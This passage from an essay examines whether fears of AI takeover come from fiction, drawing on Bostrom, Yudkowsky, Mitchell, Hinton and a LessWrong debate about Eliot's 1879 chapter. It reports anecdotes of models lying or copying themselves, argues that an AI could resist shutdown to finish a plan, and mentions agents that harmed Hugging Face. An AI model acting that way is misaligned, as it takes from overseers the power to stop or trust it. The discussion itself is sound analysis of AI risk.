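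These details weaken both anecdotes considerably. The anecdotes show that a model can lie or copy itself when someone has set up the situation for it, but not that it would choose to without prompting. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and then trick or destroy people, unless people tell them to.

Hinton replied that a capable agent doesn't need such a will, because it will work out that it has to survive to do whatever people ask. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called this a very old argument with a false assumption about intelligence. She said that a person who goes to fetch you a coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. She thinks people have modelled their picture of AI on corporations, and cites Chiang.

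Mitchell's example shows that intelligent agents don't always push a goal to its limit. But people who fetch coffee have other goals and usually obey the law, and they do avoid walking in front of a bus. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another scientist in the essay, thinks an AI could truly care about survival only if it had to maintain something like a living body. Even if he is right, a machine that doesn't care about survival could still resist being switched off because it has to stay on to carry out a plan.

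Mitchell also warned that AI systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing". Three months after the essay, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious harm without any apparent will to live.

### Good stories and true ones

Two of the writers whom critics accuse of borrowing from films had warned against it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described a "good-story bias". He argued that people overestimate the chance of scenarios that make a good plot because they encounter the future mostly in fiction. He noted that films usually show heroes fighting off an invasion of monsters or robots and rarely show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, which he thought might be much more probable.

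Yudkowsky's "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007) criticizes people who respond to any mention of advanced AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were past cases to learn from. Screenwriters chose the films' events for their effect on an audience, so those events aren't a sample of anything that happened. Yudkowsky warned that even people who reject a film's scenario may use it as a starting point and not move far enough from it.

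Details make this worse. They make a story more convincing, but each one is another thing that has to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is

0.9^10 = 0.35, or 35%.

This is a reason to doubt any exact scenario, including *AI 2027*. It is a weaker reason to doubt the general fear, because many different sequences of events could end in the same disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares present their story about Sable as only one of these.

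Writing a warning doesn't prove that Bostrom or Yudkowsky followed it. But the source of their claims matters little to whether the claims are true. Szilard's chain reaction would have been just as possible if he had never read a novel. An idea's origin matters more when people cite agreement as evidence. If ten researchers fear AI because they all saw the same film, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the film itself.

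Reassuring stories have the same weaknesses. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* points out that frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, which gives people a reason to exaggerate the danger. But a company selling AI has a reason to tell a cheerful story. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* treats people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction as rival sects, because both believe language models are about to gain godlike powers.

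Reassurances about AI can also go out of date. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* appeared when the makers of AlphaGo had taught a program to navigate the London Underground. It argued that AI had a long way to go before people should worry. That was a fair description of the technology then, but it gave readers little help in deciding when to start worrying.

Scenarios based on current language models may become dated too. *AI 2027* assumes that companies will keep training such models on ever longer tasks. If researchers find a different way to build AI, its picture of the 2030s could look as quaint as Jameson's murals. Lee's point about software that forgets every conversation could also become outdated.

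### A worry from 1879

In May 2025, David Gross posted Eliot's chapter about self-reproducing machines on LessWrong. In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, Gross (2025) was surprised by how well the chapter anticipated "AI doomerism", a mocking name for the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity. His readers argued about what the resemblance meant.

One sceptic about AI doom argued that if George Eliot could state the worry in 1879, it can't depend much on how today's neural networks work, even though people often defend it with technical arguments about them. The sceptic suggested that the worry might instead come from a feeling that artificial life is bad and biological life is good.

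Another reader under *AI Doomerism in 1879* replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed people could build a flying machine, though he knew little about aerodynamics, and that this doesn't mean the Wright brothers had no technical reasons to expect theirs to fly. The reader also argued that someone in the nineteenth century could have said that machines are tools and tools always obey (Trost says roughly this in Eliot's chapter), so people who now call AI safe on technical grounds would face the same suspicion.

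The sceptic replied that Leonardo's case concerns what is possible, whereas many people now say that doom is probable. The sceptic gave an example in which old, abstract arguments justify a 5% chance of disaster and modern deep learning raises it to 95%. In odds, that is a change from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1, so the new evidence would have to multiply the odds by

19 × 19 = 361.

The evidence from deep learning would have to be 361 times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. For someone with those estimates, this technical evidence accounts for nearly all of their confidence that disaster is coming. Someone who would already have said 95% in 1879 doesn't need technical evidence, and the sceptic thought such a person should say so.

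Others thought the change was mostly about timing. Suppose AI with human-level abilities has a 50% chance of causing disaster whenever it arrives. If the chance that it arrives within ten years rises from 10% to 60%, the chance of disaster in that decade rises from 5% to 30%, even though nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous it is. The sceptic answered that people could always have expected such AI eventually. That is a good reply about the chance of disaster at any time, but it doesn't address the chance in the next ten years.

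Another reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares have long believed that a safe superintelligence would need a precise theory of human values, and that deep learning alarms them because it may produce the superintelligence before anyone has the theory. If so, the general argument would be older than neural networks, but the high estimate would depend on them. This reply also answers the suggestion about artificial life, since very intelligent aliens that evolved naturally would be dangerous for similar reasons.

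The worry's age alone can't settle the dispute, because people have feared both fire and the number thirteen for centuries, and only fire is dangerous. A long-lived worry is evidence of danger only if people would probably have dropped it if it were wrong. Eliot and Yudkowsky may also have different worries, since Eliot feared machines that reproduce and compete, while Yudkowsky fears machines with the wrong goals. Several independent arguments strengthen a conclusion, but people should be suspicious if its supporters bring in a new argument each time an old one fails.

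In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would have no idea that it needs recharging and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argues that when a technology is far enough from anything people understand, they don't know its limits and nobody can prove a claim about it false. The same is true of claims that the technology will be harmless.

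| Position | What its supporters would need to show |
|---|---|
| The worry is robust | The same argument, and not just the same conclusion, holds for each technology; worried people said beforehand what would reassure them, and became less worried when it happened |
| The worry doesn't respond to evidence | Something happened that the argument had made unlikely, and worried people kept their estimates or would have counted the opposite result as support too |

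Language models offer a possible test, because they understand ordinary requests better than many people expected. Iceman changed his mind about his own novel for roughly this reason. The reader who brought up Leonardo also responded to evidence, becoming somewhat more hopeful because of language models and somewhat more worried when companies began training them on long tasks.

Yudkowsky's record is harder to interpret. The same reader said that many people with high estimates, including Yudkowsky, formed their views ten to twenty years ago and haven't changed them much. The sceptic believed that Yudkowsky began to call catastrophe probable only around the time deep learning emerged. Nobody in the discussion collected his dated statements to check this.
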